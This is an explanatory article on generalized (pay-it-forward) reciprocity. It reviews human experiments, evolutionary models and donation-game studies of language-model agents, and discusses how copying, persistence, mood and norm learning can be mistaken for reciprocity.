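# Generalized reciprocity and cross-partner imitation in language-model agents

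## What it means to pay help forward, and what can be mistaken for it

Generalized reciprocity means helping someone because somebody else helped you. Researchers also call it upstream reciprocity, and the everyday term is paying it forward. In the smallest case, A helps B, and B later helps C, who has never done anything for B. Experiments have found people doing this, and agents built on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can produce the same sequence. With a language model, though, the sequence alone is weak evidence of reciprocity, because several different processes lead to the same choice.

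### Who helped whom

The forms of reciprocity differ in who gives the later help and who receives it. In direct reciprocity, A helps B, and B then helps A. In reputation-based (or downstream) reciprocity, A helps B, and C, who saw it or heard of it, helps A. In generalized reciprocity, A helps B, and B helps C. Some authors use "indirect reciprocity" for the reputation-based form alone, and others use it for both forms that involve a third party.

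Chiang and Takahashi (2011), in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, give two everyday examples. People hold a door for the next person after someone held it for them, and a family were eager to sign up as organ donors after the father received an organ from a stranger. The door is the less clear example, because holding doors is also a common courtesy.

*Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* (Stanca, 2007) defines generalized reciprocity more strictly. B must accept a material loss to help C, and must do so because A's intentional behaviour seemed helpful to B. This excludes cases where B helps C because B had good luck, or would have helped C anyway. The definition also covers harm, as when B treats C badly because A treated B badly.

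Motive also matters, because in a small closed group B might help C in the hope that the favour will eventually be returned. Stanca uses the term "strong reciprocity" only where the helper can expect no benefit, now or later.

Researchers mostly study these behaviors with the donation game, in which one player can pay a cost *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*. In *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, Horita (2020) gave each donor 20 yen to keep or pass on, and doubled whatever the donor passed on, so *c* was 20 and *b* was 40. Donors are always 20 yen better off if they keep the money, so giving needs an explanation.

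In a two-way version, both players choose at the same time. Compared with neither giving, each player gains *b* − *c*, or 20 yen, if both give. If only one gives, that player loses 20 yen and the other gains 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player earns more by withholding, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both give than if neither does. In this version B has a record of moves before C arrives, whereas B has none if A is only a donor and B only a recipient.

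### What the agent has in front of it

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model's context is the text available to it at each step, which consists of the instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and the messages so far. In a donation game, the context contains the rules, the payoffs, usually a list of past moves, and a request for the next move. The model can draw only on this context and what it learned in training.

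That list of past moves stays in the agent's context when the partner changes. By default, each turn adds to the context and earlier turns remain there in full, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*. The largest windows hold a million tokens (word fragments), and a ten-round game fills a tiny part of one. On most recent Claude models, the agent's earlier reasoning stays as well. So when C arrives, B can normally still see everything A did, word for word, along with everything B did and perhaps B's stated reasons.

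Developers can start the meeting with C in an empty context, or replace the old messages with a summary. A summary might drop the individual moves and keep a verdict, such as "A was generous". The agent would then have less to copy but just as much reason to reciprocate.

The contents of the record can change behaviour a great deal. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds with the same partners. The open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in only 20.6 percent when it could see the last eighty. When the researchers replaced the visible history with invented cooperative records of the same length, cooperation largely recovered across their tests. But the histories in these games list every player's decisions, so the replacement changed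 the record of the agent's own moves as well as its partners', and either change could have caused the recovery.

### The carry-over effect

To say that A's help made a difference, one has to compare two situations:

carry-over effect = P(B helps C | A helped B) − P(B helps C | A did not help B)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose B helps C in 70 of 100 runs after A helped B, and in 45 of 100 runs after A did not. The carry-over effect is 25 percentage points. We need both rates because B might help 70 percent of all strangers, regardless of what A did. To find out whether A's help raised the rate or A's refusal lowered it, we also need the rate for a B that has met nobody yet.

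Studies where the partner stays the same often use the same subtraction to measure direct reciprocity, and recent models score high. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected, a gap of 88.3 points. For the older GPT-4o, the gap was 48.9 points. These gaps don't show how much of the effect would carry over to a new partner, and a carry-over effect above zero is itself hard to interpret.

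### One transcript, five explanations

Suppose B plays five rounds of the two-way game with A, and both choose the move labeled "Give" in every round. B then reads in its instructions that it has a new partner, C, and chooses "Give" again.

Generalized reciprocity is one explanation. B gives to C because A gave to B, and A's move has this effect because it was help.

An agent that persists in its own earlier moves could also appear to be paying help forward. If B has chosen "Give" five times, it may choose it a sixth time whatever A did. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Each new token drew disproportionately on tokens at about the same position in the agent's own earlier responses. Attention to those responses also grew as the conversation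 got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed roughly level. In effect, the models treated their own past answers as examples to follow. Across eight tasks, such as mazes and web shopping, the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history in view and 68.9 when the researchers periodically cleared most of it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. These results make persistence plausible in a donation game but don't show it there, because none of the tasks involves a partner to help.

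Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran five commercial models through 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. In all five, an agent's next move was more strongly associated with its own last move than with its partner's, narrowly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by a wide margin for the others. I would not attribute all of this to agents repeating their last move, because half were instructed to be cooperative and half to be selfish, and a steady disposition of either kind also produces long runs of the same move.

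Partner-move copying is the explanation that B simply repeats A's move. A's "Give" is in the context, and B reproduces it whether or not it counts as help. Agents do copy others in this way in at least one other setting. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), networked players guess locations in search of a high payoff. The standard language-model agents guessed close to a neighbour's previous guess 77 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people, and their copying had little to do with the payoff it brought.

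Theoretical models do not help distinguish copying from reciprocity. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) represents pure generalized reciprocity as a strategy that repeats the last co-player's action in the next interaction. That definition works in a mathematical model where the only actions are helping and not helping. But actions in a prompt also have names, and an agent can repeat a name without regard to what the action does.

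Mood-like priming does not require a move that the model can copy. Five rounds of generosity, perhaps with a few thank-yous, fill the context with pleasant content, which may make the model's choices more agreeable generally. A cheerful news story might have the same effect. "Mood-like" describes a shift in output and does not imply that the model has feelings. Research on humans does not always separate mood from reciprocity. Pal and colleagues, for example, illustrate generalized reciprocity with a man who is in a positive mood because someone has just cooperated with him.

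Norm learning is the most sensible of the rival explanations. B infers from A's behaviour how people here behave, or what the game's designer expects, and acts accordingly toward C. Stanca points out that people's dealings with anonymous partners give them information about how cooperative the whole group is. Language models may be especially prone to this kind of inference, because developers routinely put examples in a prompt to show what they want, and five rounds of mutual giving look a lot like a set of examples.

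### A windfall and a habit

Two other possible explanations depend less on A. The first is a windfall effect: after five rounds of A's giving, B is richer and may give more because it has more. A lottery prize of the same size would have the same effect. Human gratitude appears to work differently, since early experiments reviewed in *What is gratitude research missing?* found that it depends on whether the benefactor meant to help, how much the benefactor gave up to help, and how much the help was worth to the recipient. Those experiments asked about imagined situations, but a lottery prize in any case involves no intention to help.

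The other possibility is that B helps everyone. Chiang and Takahashi's simulation includes such a type, the "classical cooperator", which starts giving without having received anything and ignores what it receives. Such an agent has a carry-over effect of zero, so comparing the two rates identifies it, but not if everybody in the record cooperates. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, a small study of small open models, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all hundred rounds, both with a fixed partner and with partners it believed were changing. It earned 300 points in each condition, at three points per round of mutual cooperation, so its opponent never defected. The model may well cooperate out of fixed habit, but a flawless reciprocator would have left the same record.

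### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

Paying help forward is hard to identify largely because most games give both players the same short list of labeled moves. Han and colleagues' prompts call the moves "Option A" and "Option B" for both players and include a running history of both players' choices. Help received and help given therefore appear as the same text, and an agent that repeats that text could have copied it from either its partner's earlier moves or its own.

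The columns also tend to agree. Models that reciprocate strongly with the same partner soon settle into matching moves, so B has usually helped A in the same histories in which A helped B. This can produce a large carry-over effect even if A's move has no influence on how B treats C. For example, B might ignore its partners and repeat its own last move 90 percent of the time. If B's last move with A matched A's in 80 percent of the histories, whichever move A made, then B helps C with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 after A helped and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 after A refused. The carry-over effect is then 48 percentage points.

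People's choices show a similar mix of influences. In Horita's game with changing partners, participants saw their own last move and the last move of the person upstream, and a statistical model using both moves predicted their choices better than a model using either alone.

### Where the behaviour will extend

The explanations fit the same transcript but have different implications for almost any later use of the agent. For example, a purchasing agent might deal generously with new suppliers after one supplier treated it well. If it is copying a label, the generosity may disappear when the next supplier's system uses different commands. If it has learned a norm, a single hostile supplier could lead it to treat all the others harshly.

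| Explanation | Extra help for C should also appear when | It should disappear when |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized reciprocity | helping C takes a new form or has a new name | B's gain came from a lottery |
| Own-move persistence | B gave to A and A gave nothing back | A gave and B kept its money |
| Partner-move copying | A chose the same label in a game where it helped nobody | helping C has a different label |
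| Mood-like priming | the context holds good news from any source | equally bad news offsets A's help |
| Norm learning | B has only watched others in the group help each other | B learns that C's group has other customs |
| Windfall effect | B is richer for any reason | A's help leaves B with no more to spend |
| Fixed habit | never: C gets the same help after any history | there is no extra help to lose |

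More than one row can apply to the same agent. A carry-over effect of 25 points might be 15 points of persistence and 10 of norm learning, or mostly reciprocity with small contributions from the other rows. The mixture may also differ between models.

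## Evidence that people help strangers after being helped

People who have received help from one person give more, on average, to the next person. The effect is modest. It was about nine percentage points in the experiment that best controls for the money a gift brings, and in a long series of decisions it had disappeared by the third. These figures are a benchmark for tests of language-model agents. If an agent's help to strangers rose by far more, such as 60 points, it would be worth ruling out copying first.

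### How much more people give

*Pay it forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2025) uses three games to separate reciprocity from the windfall effect. Each has three players in a line, A, B and C, and chips worth a dollar each. A player may pass one chip to the next in line, who receives two. In two of the games, A starts with three chips and B with one, so a gift from A brings B up to three. In the control game, A can't give and B starts with three. Both after a gift and in the control game, A has two chips, B has three and C has none when B decides whether to pass a chip to C, so the situations differ only in what happened earlier.

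| What happened before B's choice | Chips of A, B, C if B keeps | Chips of A, B, C if B gives | How often B gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gave (B could have given to C in any case) | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 54.1% |
| A gave (B could not have given to C otherwise) | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 53.1% |
| A had no choice | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 44.7% |
| A kept | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 2 | 23.3% |

The carry-over effect is about 31 points when A giving is compared with A keeping. But after A keeps, B has only one chip and would have nothing left after giving it away. The comparison with the control game holds everyone's money constant and shows an effect of 8.4 or 9.4 points, depending on the game. The other 21 points may come from B's resentment or from B having so little, and these games can't separate the two.

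To find out why people gave, Chuan and Zhang wrote down a utility function for B: B's own money, plus a term for altruism (B values other players' money), a term for inequity aversion (B dislikes having more or less than others) and a term for reciprocity:

reciprocity term = Z × (A's kindness to B) × (B's kindness to C)

Z is how much B cares about reciprocity. Kindness is what a choice gives the other player, minus the midpoint of what the chooser could have given. C gets two chips if B gives and none if B refuses, so the midpoint is one, and B's kindness is +1 for giving or −1 for refusing. B gains utility by giving if A was kind and by refusing if A was unkind. If A had no choice, A's kindness is zero, so the reciprocity term is zero too.

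Participants stated what they would do in every situation, so Chuan and Zhang could count how many had a full set of choices that fitted each version of the model. With all three terms, the model fits 90 percent of participants. It fits 88 percent without inequity aversion, 70 percent without reciprocity, and 30 percent without altruism. Because these are shares of people, not of motives, the 60-point drop without altruism doesn't mean that altruism accounts for 60 percent of the effect. Removing a term also can't increase the share of people the model fits. The order of the drops is still informative. Most giving in these games can be explained without an earlier gift, as the 44.7 percent in the control game already suggests, and reciprocity is needed to account for about one person in five.

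People were not more generous when their gift could start a chain. A gave 39 to 40 percent of the time when B could pass the kindness on, less often than B gave in the control game. Chuan and Zhang attribute this partly to inequity aversion, since a gift from A leaves A with two chips and B with three, whereas B's gift in the control game leaves everyone equal.

Outside such a simple game, people usually have several reasons to give. Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy (2020), in *The robustness of reciprocity*, recruited 709 people online and told them how others had behaved before asking how many of 10 points they would give to someone. The experimenters doubled each point given. They crossed four reasons for giving: the recipient had helped the participant or could do so later, somebody else had helped the participant, onlookers could reward the participant, or the recipient had been generous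 to others. Each reason had three versions, which made 81 conditions, and each participant saw six of them. The other players were fictitious, and a computer drew their gifts at random, so how much a participant received did not depend on what the participant had done before. Tests of language models use scripted histories for the same reason.

Participants passed on 0.13 points more for every point they received from somebody else, and the relation was linear. Information about the recipient's generosity weakened the effect but did not remove it. Receiving points from two donors had no more effect than receiving the same total from one. This is as consistent with a windfall effect as with gratitude, because the points were supposed to be worth money. Chuan and Zhang make this objection to many of the earlier experiments.

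### Help returned and help passed on

There is surprisingly little evidence that people repay a benefactor more readily than they help a stranger. Stanca describes a trust game experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), a design that researchers have since tried on GPT-4. In a trust game, a sender transfers money, the experimenter multiplies it, and a responder may send some back. Each group in the experiment had two senders and two responders. Responders could repay their own sender in one treatment, but in another they could pay only the other sender, without knowing what that sender had given.

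Senders gave more when their own responder could repay them, yet those responders returned proportionally less. On average, responders paid out more than the original transfer only when the money went to the other sender. The difference was not statistically significant, and Stanca objects that a return rate is a poor measure of reciprocity. For example, a responder who always pays 6 returns 20 percent more than the sender gave if that was 5, and 40 percent less if it was 10. Since senders gave less in the indirect treatment, responders who ignored how much they received could have produced the whole pattern.

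Stanca's experiment tested whether people give more when they have received more. Students in Milan played in groups of four, each with 20 tokens, and the experimenter tripled every token sent. Responders first said how much they would send for each of the 21 amounts they might have received. Then they learned the real amount and chose again, and a coin toss decided which choice counted for payment. Each treatment had 24 responders.

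| Correlation between amount received and amount sent | Repaying one's own sender | Paying the other sender |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for all 21 possible amounts | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Decision after learning the real amount | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Stanca's main finding, that generalized reciprocity is stronger than direct reciprocity, comes from the first row. One plausible explanation is that if B can repay A, A's gift may be an investment, so B has less reason to feel grateful for it. A looks more sincere if the return will come from someone else. But the order is reversed in the second row, and a regression on the real decisions found no significant difference between the treatments. Stanca also notes that answering for 21 amounts in a row could encourage graded responses. The safer conclusion is that, in a single encounter, people pass help on about as strongly as they return it. The gap between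 the two rows also shows that the method matters, because what people say they would do in each case can differ a good deal from what they do once they are in it.

### What happens after the first few decisions

Participants in all of these experiments made only one or a few decisions. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) had participants make up to 45. They put 131 people into groups of 17 or 19 and ran long anonymous chains through each group. Each participant learned whether the person before them had donated, then either kept some money or gave it to the next person, who received double the amount. The same people also played a reputation game, in which they learned what the next person had done for the person after that.

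In the pay-it-forward game, receiving a donation significantly affected whether participants gave in the first two rounds, but not in the later rounds taken together. Averaged over all rounds, participants gave 42 percent of the time whether or not they had received a donation. In the reputation game, they gave 71 percent of the time to people who had donated and 47 percent to people who had not, and that gap persisted.

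The giving that remained in the pay-it-forward game seems to have come from generous individuals. People whom a questionnaire had classed as prosocial a month or two earlier gave more, however they had been treated. Runs of consecutive donations were also no longer than independent decisions would produce. If everyone gives 42 percent of the time regardless of treatment, about 3 percent of runs reach a fifth donor by chance, and an observer might well mistake one of these for generosity spreading from person to person.

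Horita and colleagues don't think this contradicts the earlier findings, since most earlier experiments had each person decide only once, and their own participants behaved the same way at first. Other researchers who found a lasting effect had used fixed circles of three or four people, in which a favour can return to the person who did it. The effect doesn't always disappear, though. In Horita's later game with changing partners, the upstream player's last move still helped to predict what people did. In a test with many rounds, the early decisions need a separate analysis, because an average over all 45 rounds would have shown no effect, although there was one in the first two.

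### Passing on harm

Stanca's definition of generalized reciprocity covers harm as well as help, and some researchers think people pass on harm more reliably. *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* (Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Gray, Ward and Norton (2014) with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants first received $6, $3 or nothing out of $6 from someone else, and then divided $6 with a third person. Those who had received nothing kept most of the money, while those who had received $3 gave half. Those who had received all $6 also gave only half, so participants passed on greed but not exceptional generosity.

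This asymmetry may be weaker evidence about human nature than it seems. Many people consider an equal split fair, so someone who already gives half has little reason to give more, however grateful they are, but has plenty of room to give less. The result does count against a simple windfall effect, since the people who received $6 were the richest and gave no more than those who had received $3.

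Umetani and colleagues studied taking instead of stingy giving. In their game, A, B and C start with 100 yen each. A may take any amount from B, and B may then take any amount from C. The researchers told participants that the computer would assign roles at random, but every participant was B. A took all of their money, half of it or none. Some participants were told that A had chosen the amount, and others that something like a roulette wheel had chosen it for A. The researchers recruited 594 people online and obtained 437 usable responses.

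On average, participants took about as much from C as they had lost to A. The amount lost had a large effect, but whether A had meant to take it had no detectable effect. This makes the result hard to classify, because on Stanca's definition, B's behaviour counts as reciprocity only if A's *intentional* treatment of B caused it. Someone who loses 100 yen to a roulette wheel and takes 100 yen from a bystander recovers the loss without retaliating against anyone. The result looks like a windfall effect in reverse, and Umetani and colleagues themselves connect it to earlier findings that people will recover a loss at a third party's expense.

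Intention did matter to some participants. When A had deliberately taken everything, people with a stronger belief in ultimate justice, the idea that the world eventually puts wrongs right, took more from C. When the taking was not deliberate, the belief made no difference. An earlier experiment had found that belief in a just world makes people pass on more help. One of Umetani and colleagues' interpretations is that the belief lets people justify compensating themselves after a deliberate wrong.

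### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best-known examples of paying it forward come from drive-through restaurants. In 2012 a customer at a Tim Hortons in Winnipeg paid for the next customer's coffee, starting a chain of 228 people. Chuan and Zhang mention a 900-car chain at a Dairy Queen in Minnesota.

We can learn little from these chains. Even if 99 percent of customers passed the favour on, a chain would reach 228 people only about one time in ten, so either the rate in Winnipeg was extraordinarily high or the chain was a lucky one among many that nobody reported. A high rate wouldn't be so strange, because a customer whose order is already paid for can pay for the next car and spend about what they had expected to spend anyway. Nobody counted how many customers would have paid for a stranger without having received anything, and testing for a carry-over effect requires that comparison.

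A field experiment tested for the effect and didn't find it. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity*, used a website whose members request and offer free services. They created new member profiles that differed only in their history of providing the service, then sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to agree if the requester's profile showed a history of serving others, but not detectably more likely if they themselves had received the service from third parties.

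The positive result is more reliable than the null result, because experimenters can assign a requester's history but can't easily assign the responder's. The null result also involves help that members may have received well before the request arrived, whereas in the laboratory games the gift comes minutes before the decision and is almost the only information the participant has. An effect found in those games might be real but too weak to detect on a busy website.

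### Why the behaviour is an evolutionary puzzle

Direct reciprocity makes sense for a selfish player who will meet the same partner again, and helping in public can be worthwhile for the reputation it builds. Passing help to an anonymous stranger brings neither benefit. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) shows this problem with a model of two types.

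Suppose a share *x* of a large population are upstream reciprocators and the rest are defectors, who never help. At any moment a fraction *h* of the reciprocators are grateful enough to help whomever they meet. Each player meets a reciprocator with probability *x*, and that reciprocator helps with probability *h*, so everybody can expect to receive *xhb*, whichever type they are. Only the reciprocators pay for it:

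reciprocator's average payoff = *xhb* − *hc*

defector's average payoff = *xhb*

Dubey and Chakraborty set *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1. With *h* = 0.7 and equal numbers of defectors and reciprocators, a defector earns 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35 and a reciprocator earns 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28. If reciprocators make up 90 percent of the population, defectors earn 0.63 and reciprocators earn 0.56. The gap is always *ch*, here 0.07. More reciprocators mean more help for both types, so the gap doesn't close.

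If the more successful type spreads, through offspring or imitation, the share of reciprocators changes at the rate −*ch* · *x*(1 − *x*). This rate is negative whenever both types are present, so reciprocators decline until almost none are left. Random switching between types keeps a few in the population. With a switching rate of 0.001 and the values above, reciprocators settle at 1.4 percent of the population.

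Treating *h* as fixed is a simplification. In a population full of defectors, few reciprocators would have received help recently, so few would be grateful. The reciprocators' disadvantage would shrink, but only because they had stopped helping. Dubey and Chakraborty saw this in simulations where each agent remembers how its last donor treated it. Reciprocators became somewhat more common in larger populations, while cooperation stayed near zero.

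The argument is about which behaviors spread when selection depends on payoffs, and it doesn't predict what an individual person will do in a laboratory. It applies even less to a language model, which can learn the pattern from human writing without ever having given up *c* to help someone.

### What could keep it alive

Upstream reciprocity can survive only if help reaches helpers more often than defectors, or if refusing to help eventually hurts the person who refused. Reputation can direct more help to helpers. Dubey and Chakraborty add a third type, who helps only people with a good reputation. This type helps upstream reciprocators who have been seen helping, but not defectors. If 80 percent of upstream reciprocators have a good reputation, the extra help they receive outweighs what they lose by helping others when the third type makes up more than *ch* / 0.8*b*, or 8.75 percent, of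 the population. Depending on the parameter values, the three types can then coexist, or the third type can take over.

Nowak and Roch (2007) analysed upstream reciprocity with two probabilities, one for starting a chain of help and one for passing it on. Iwagami and Masuda (2010) summarize the result in *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks*, writing that upstream reciprocity could evolve only together with another mechanism, such as repeated meetings between the same two players or a population arranged along a line so that helpers have other helpers as neighbours.

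Iwagami and Masuda tested the same strategies on larger networks of 10,000 players, who had eight contacts each on average and sometimes copied their best-earning neighbour. Generous players always start a chain and pass help on 80 percent of the time, so a chain among them lasts for five acts of help on average. Generosity failed to spread when every player had exactly eight randomly chosen contacts, even with a benefit ten times the cost. In a run where a few players had a very large number of contacts, as in many real social networks, it spread to the whole population with a benefit only one and a half times the cost.

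The difference comes from the well-connected players, or hubs. Chains of help often pass through them. A generous hub grows richer when its neighbours become generous, while a defecting hub turns its neighbours into defectors and loses their help. At every stage of that run, defectors earned more on average than generous players, as they must in the two-type model. Defectors still died out because players copied their richest neighbour, usually a generous hub.

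A network alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Dubey and Chakraborty gave every player the same number of contacts, and without reputation, defectors dominated throughout. Under one of their rules for replacing players, reciprocators did best with three contacts each, or with four when reputation-based helpers were present. With fewer contacts, reciprocators were surrounded by defectors, and with more, defectors got into their clusters. They did especially badly in a ring, although Nowak and Roch had found analytically, and Iwagami and Masuda in simulations, that cooperation could survive there. Dubey and Chakraborty attribute this to their rule replacing the whole population at once, which breaks up clusters of helpers before they can grow.

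Repeated meetings in a finite group can also sustain cooperation, because a person who refuses to help may eventually be refused help as a result. In the model by Pal and colleagues, players can use direct, reputation-based or generalized reciprocity, or a mixture. Everyone cooperating through generalized reciprocity is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by departing from it alone, if δ > *c*/*b*, where δ is the chance that the same two players will meet again. Direct reciprocity requires the same condition.

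The two differ greatly in how much forgiveness they can afford. Let *q* be the probability of cooperating after a defection, and *n* the number of players. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if *q* stays at or below these limits:

direct reciprocity: 1 − *c* / *b*δ

generalized reciprocity: 1 − [*c* + *c*δ(*n* − 2)] / [*b*δ + *c*δ(*n* − 2)]

With 50 players, *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and δ close to 1, direct reciprocators can forgive up to 80 percent of defections, but generalized reciprocators can forgive less than 8 percent. A refusal to help has to pass through many people before it reaches the person responsible, and even a little forgiveness along the way can stop it.

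A population may also never settle into an equilibrium that exists. When Pal and colleagues let players imitate each other and rarely try anything new, generalized reciprocity undermined cooperation that would otherwise have lasted. In a population where everybody cooperates, players who return help to the partner who helped them earn the same as players who pass help on to others, so the players who pass it on can spread by chance. Once they are common, defectors spread too, because these players respond to a defection by punishing whoever they meet next instead of the defector. When players experimented more often, direct reciprocity persisted and cooperation survived.

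Nowak and Roch suggested that direct reciprocity helps generalized reciprocity evolve. Pal and colleagues found the opposite, and they attribute the disagreement to how each model defines direct reciprocity. In Nowak and Roch's model, it works like an immediate reward for someone who has just helped. In Pal and colleagues' model, players choose whether to rely on their history with their current partner or on their most recent experience with anyone, and relying on their history with the partner usually yields a higher payoff.

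Material payoffs therefore don't explain the human behaviour, at least in large groups. Pal and colleagues suggest that it may have emerged for other reasons. They cite a neurological study that linked paying it forward to empathy, and reputation-based helping to more self-centred thinking.

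## How human and animal studies separate gratitude, mood and imitation

Since helping strangers after being helped rarely benefits the helper, psychologists have looked for its cause in how being helped affects a person. After A helps B, gratitude, a better mood or A's example could each make B more likely to help C, so experimenters have had to create situations where only one of these is present. Biologists have done something similar with rats and monkeys. Most of these situations can serve as controls in a test of language-model agents, although some rule out less than their designers hoped.

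### Good luck without a helper

One way to test for mood is to give B a pleasant surprise that isn't anybody's doing. Isen and Levin (1972) did this by leaving dimes in the coin returns of public telephones. After the call, a stranger dropped an armload of papers nearby. The stranger got help from 88 percent of the callers who had found a dime and 4 percent of those who had not.

Finding a dime raised helping from 4 to 88 percent in the 1972 experiment, while a deliberate gift in Chuan and Zhang's games raised it by about nine points. If the dime result is right, mood alone could explain all the paying forward that anyone has measured, which is a serious problem for claims of generalized reciprocity. But such a large effect from ten cents is suspicious, and a later version of the experiment did not hold up. In *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, Levin and Isen replaced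 the dropped papers with a letter that someone seemed to have lost, and again found more helping after a dime. Weyant and Clark repeated this version in *Dimes and Helping* (1976), and people who had found a dime were no more likely to mail the letter than people who had not. Mailing a letter is different from helping someone in person, so the failure doesn't directly refute the 1972 result. Still, a mood that increases helping so much in one situation ought to have some effect in the other.

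Schmid, Schneeberger and Taborsky (2017), in *Feel good, do good?*, point out that somebody must have left the dime, so a caller who found it and then helped might have been passing on a stranger's generosity. They raise a similar objection to a restaurant experiment in which waiters who brought candy with the bill received larger tips, because the diners could have been repaying the waiter.

Studies that use weather, music or films to improve mood come closer to separating good mood from gratitude, because no one has helped the participants, but their results are inconsistent. For example, North, Tarrant and Hargreaves (2004) found that people who had heard cheerful music were more willing to hand out leaflets than people who had heard annoying music, but no more willing to sign a petition.

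An experiment with films suggests that mood and reciprocity change behaviour in different ways. Participants watched a funny or a sad film and then played a game in which one player could send money and the other could respond with costly effort. After the funny film, responders were more generous, making an effort even if they had received nothing. After the sad film, their effort depended more on how much they had received. If a good mood from a film works like this in a pay-it-forward game, it will raise B's help to C whether or not A helped B. Subtracting B's rate of helping when A did not help from the rate when A did will then remove most of the mood's effect. It will not remove the effect of a mood caused by A's help, so detecting that effect requires another group that receives the same benefit by luck.

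### Gratitude compared with amusement

Bartlett and DeSteno (2006), in *Gratitude and prosocial behavior*, compared gratitude with another pleasant feeling, amusement. They staged encounters that left some participants grateful, then had someone ask for help with an unpleasant task. In their first study, the person asking was the one who had helped the grateful participants. These participants worked harder for that person, and a general good mood did not have the same effect. Participants' feelings of gratitude also explained their helping better than their awareness of the norm of returning favours.

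In the second study, a stranger asked for the help, and gratitude increased helping there too. This is the basic pay-it-forward pattern, and the comparison with amusement makes it hard to attribute to good mood alone. However, the grateful participants, unlike the amused ones, had also just seen someone behave helpfully, so the comparison does not rule out imitation or norm learning.

In the third study, the extra help to strangers faded when the researchers reminded participants what had caused their warm feeling. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people consciously decide to pass a kindness on. Someone who helps C because A's kindness deserves to be passed on should not stop when reminded of A's kindness. A better explanation is that participants took the feeling to be about the person in front of them, and corrected for it once they traced it to somebody else. Being helped still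 caused the extra help, but only while participants overlooked the source of the feeling.

DeSteno later found a similar effect with money. According to Northeastern University's *Gratitude and financial virtue*, participants who were grateful for staged help with a computer gave away 25 percent more than a control group, whether or not they had met the recipient. It is less certain that gratitude matters more than norms, because later research on everyday support among friends, partners and relatives found that adherence to the norm of reciprocity explained helping that earlier work had attributed to gratitude.

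### The same treatment from a person or a program

If B is responding to having been helped, it should matter whether A meant to help. *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two rounds of the dictator game. Each participant first received either 30 or 70 of 100 tokens, then divided another 100 tokens with a new person. Some participants believed that another player had chosen their share, and others believed that a computer had picked it at random.

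| Who chose the participant's share | Tokens given to C after receiving 70 | Tokens given to C after receiving 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another player | 52.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
| A program, at random | 47.3 | 45.4 | 1.9 |

The difference of 1.9 tokens was not statistically significant. Participants in both rows received the same amounts, so the program also serves as a control for windfalls. Luck had little effect on what people passed on. A second experiment, in which people divided interesting and dull jobs instead of tokens, produced much the same pattern.

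Other evidence on intention is less clear. Herne and colleagues earlier made the same comparison between a person and a program and found no effect. Their participants had to state a response to every possible offer, which may have made them focus on the amounts rather than on who had chosen them. Umetani and colleagues also found no detectable effect of intention when A took money that B already had.

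### Receiving help and watching others receive it

Anyone who receives help also sees an example of helping. Tsvetkova and Macy (2014), in *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, separated the effects of receiving help and seeing it with an invitation-only online game. They put participants into groups of 150. Each invited player received a base payment of $1 or $2 plus a $1 bonus, and could give up the bonus to invite a randomly chosen stranger in the group, who would get the same payment and the same choice.

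The experimenters invited some players, called seeds, directly. Other players, called invitees, were invited because another participant had given up a bonus. The two groups received the same instructions, except for one sentence telling invitees that another participant's donation had made their invitation possible. Seeds and invitees received the same money, so a windfall can't explain a difference between them. Because the players were anonymous, they couldn't repay a donor or build a reputation.

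Some players could also see how many invitations others in their group had donated so far, ranging from 0 to 223, and a list of who had given to whom. A seed who saw this list had many examples to imitate but had not received help from anyone on it.

| Comparison | Odds of giving multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|
| Invitees v. seeds, neither shown others' donations | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| Seeds shown 0–75 donations v. seeds shown nothing | 11.4 | 0.04 |
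| Seeds shown 76–150 donations v. seeds shown nothing | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Seeds shown 151 or more donations v. seeds shown nothing | 0.2 | 0.28 |

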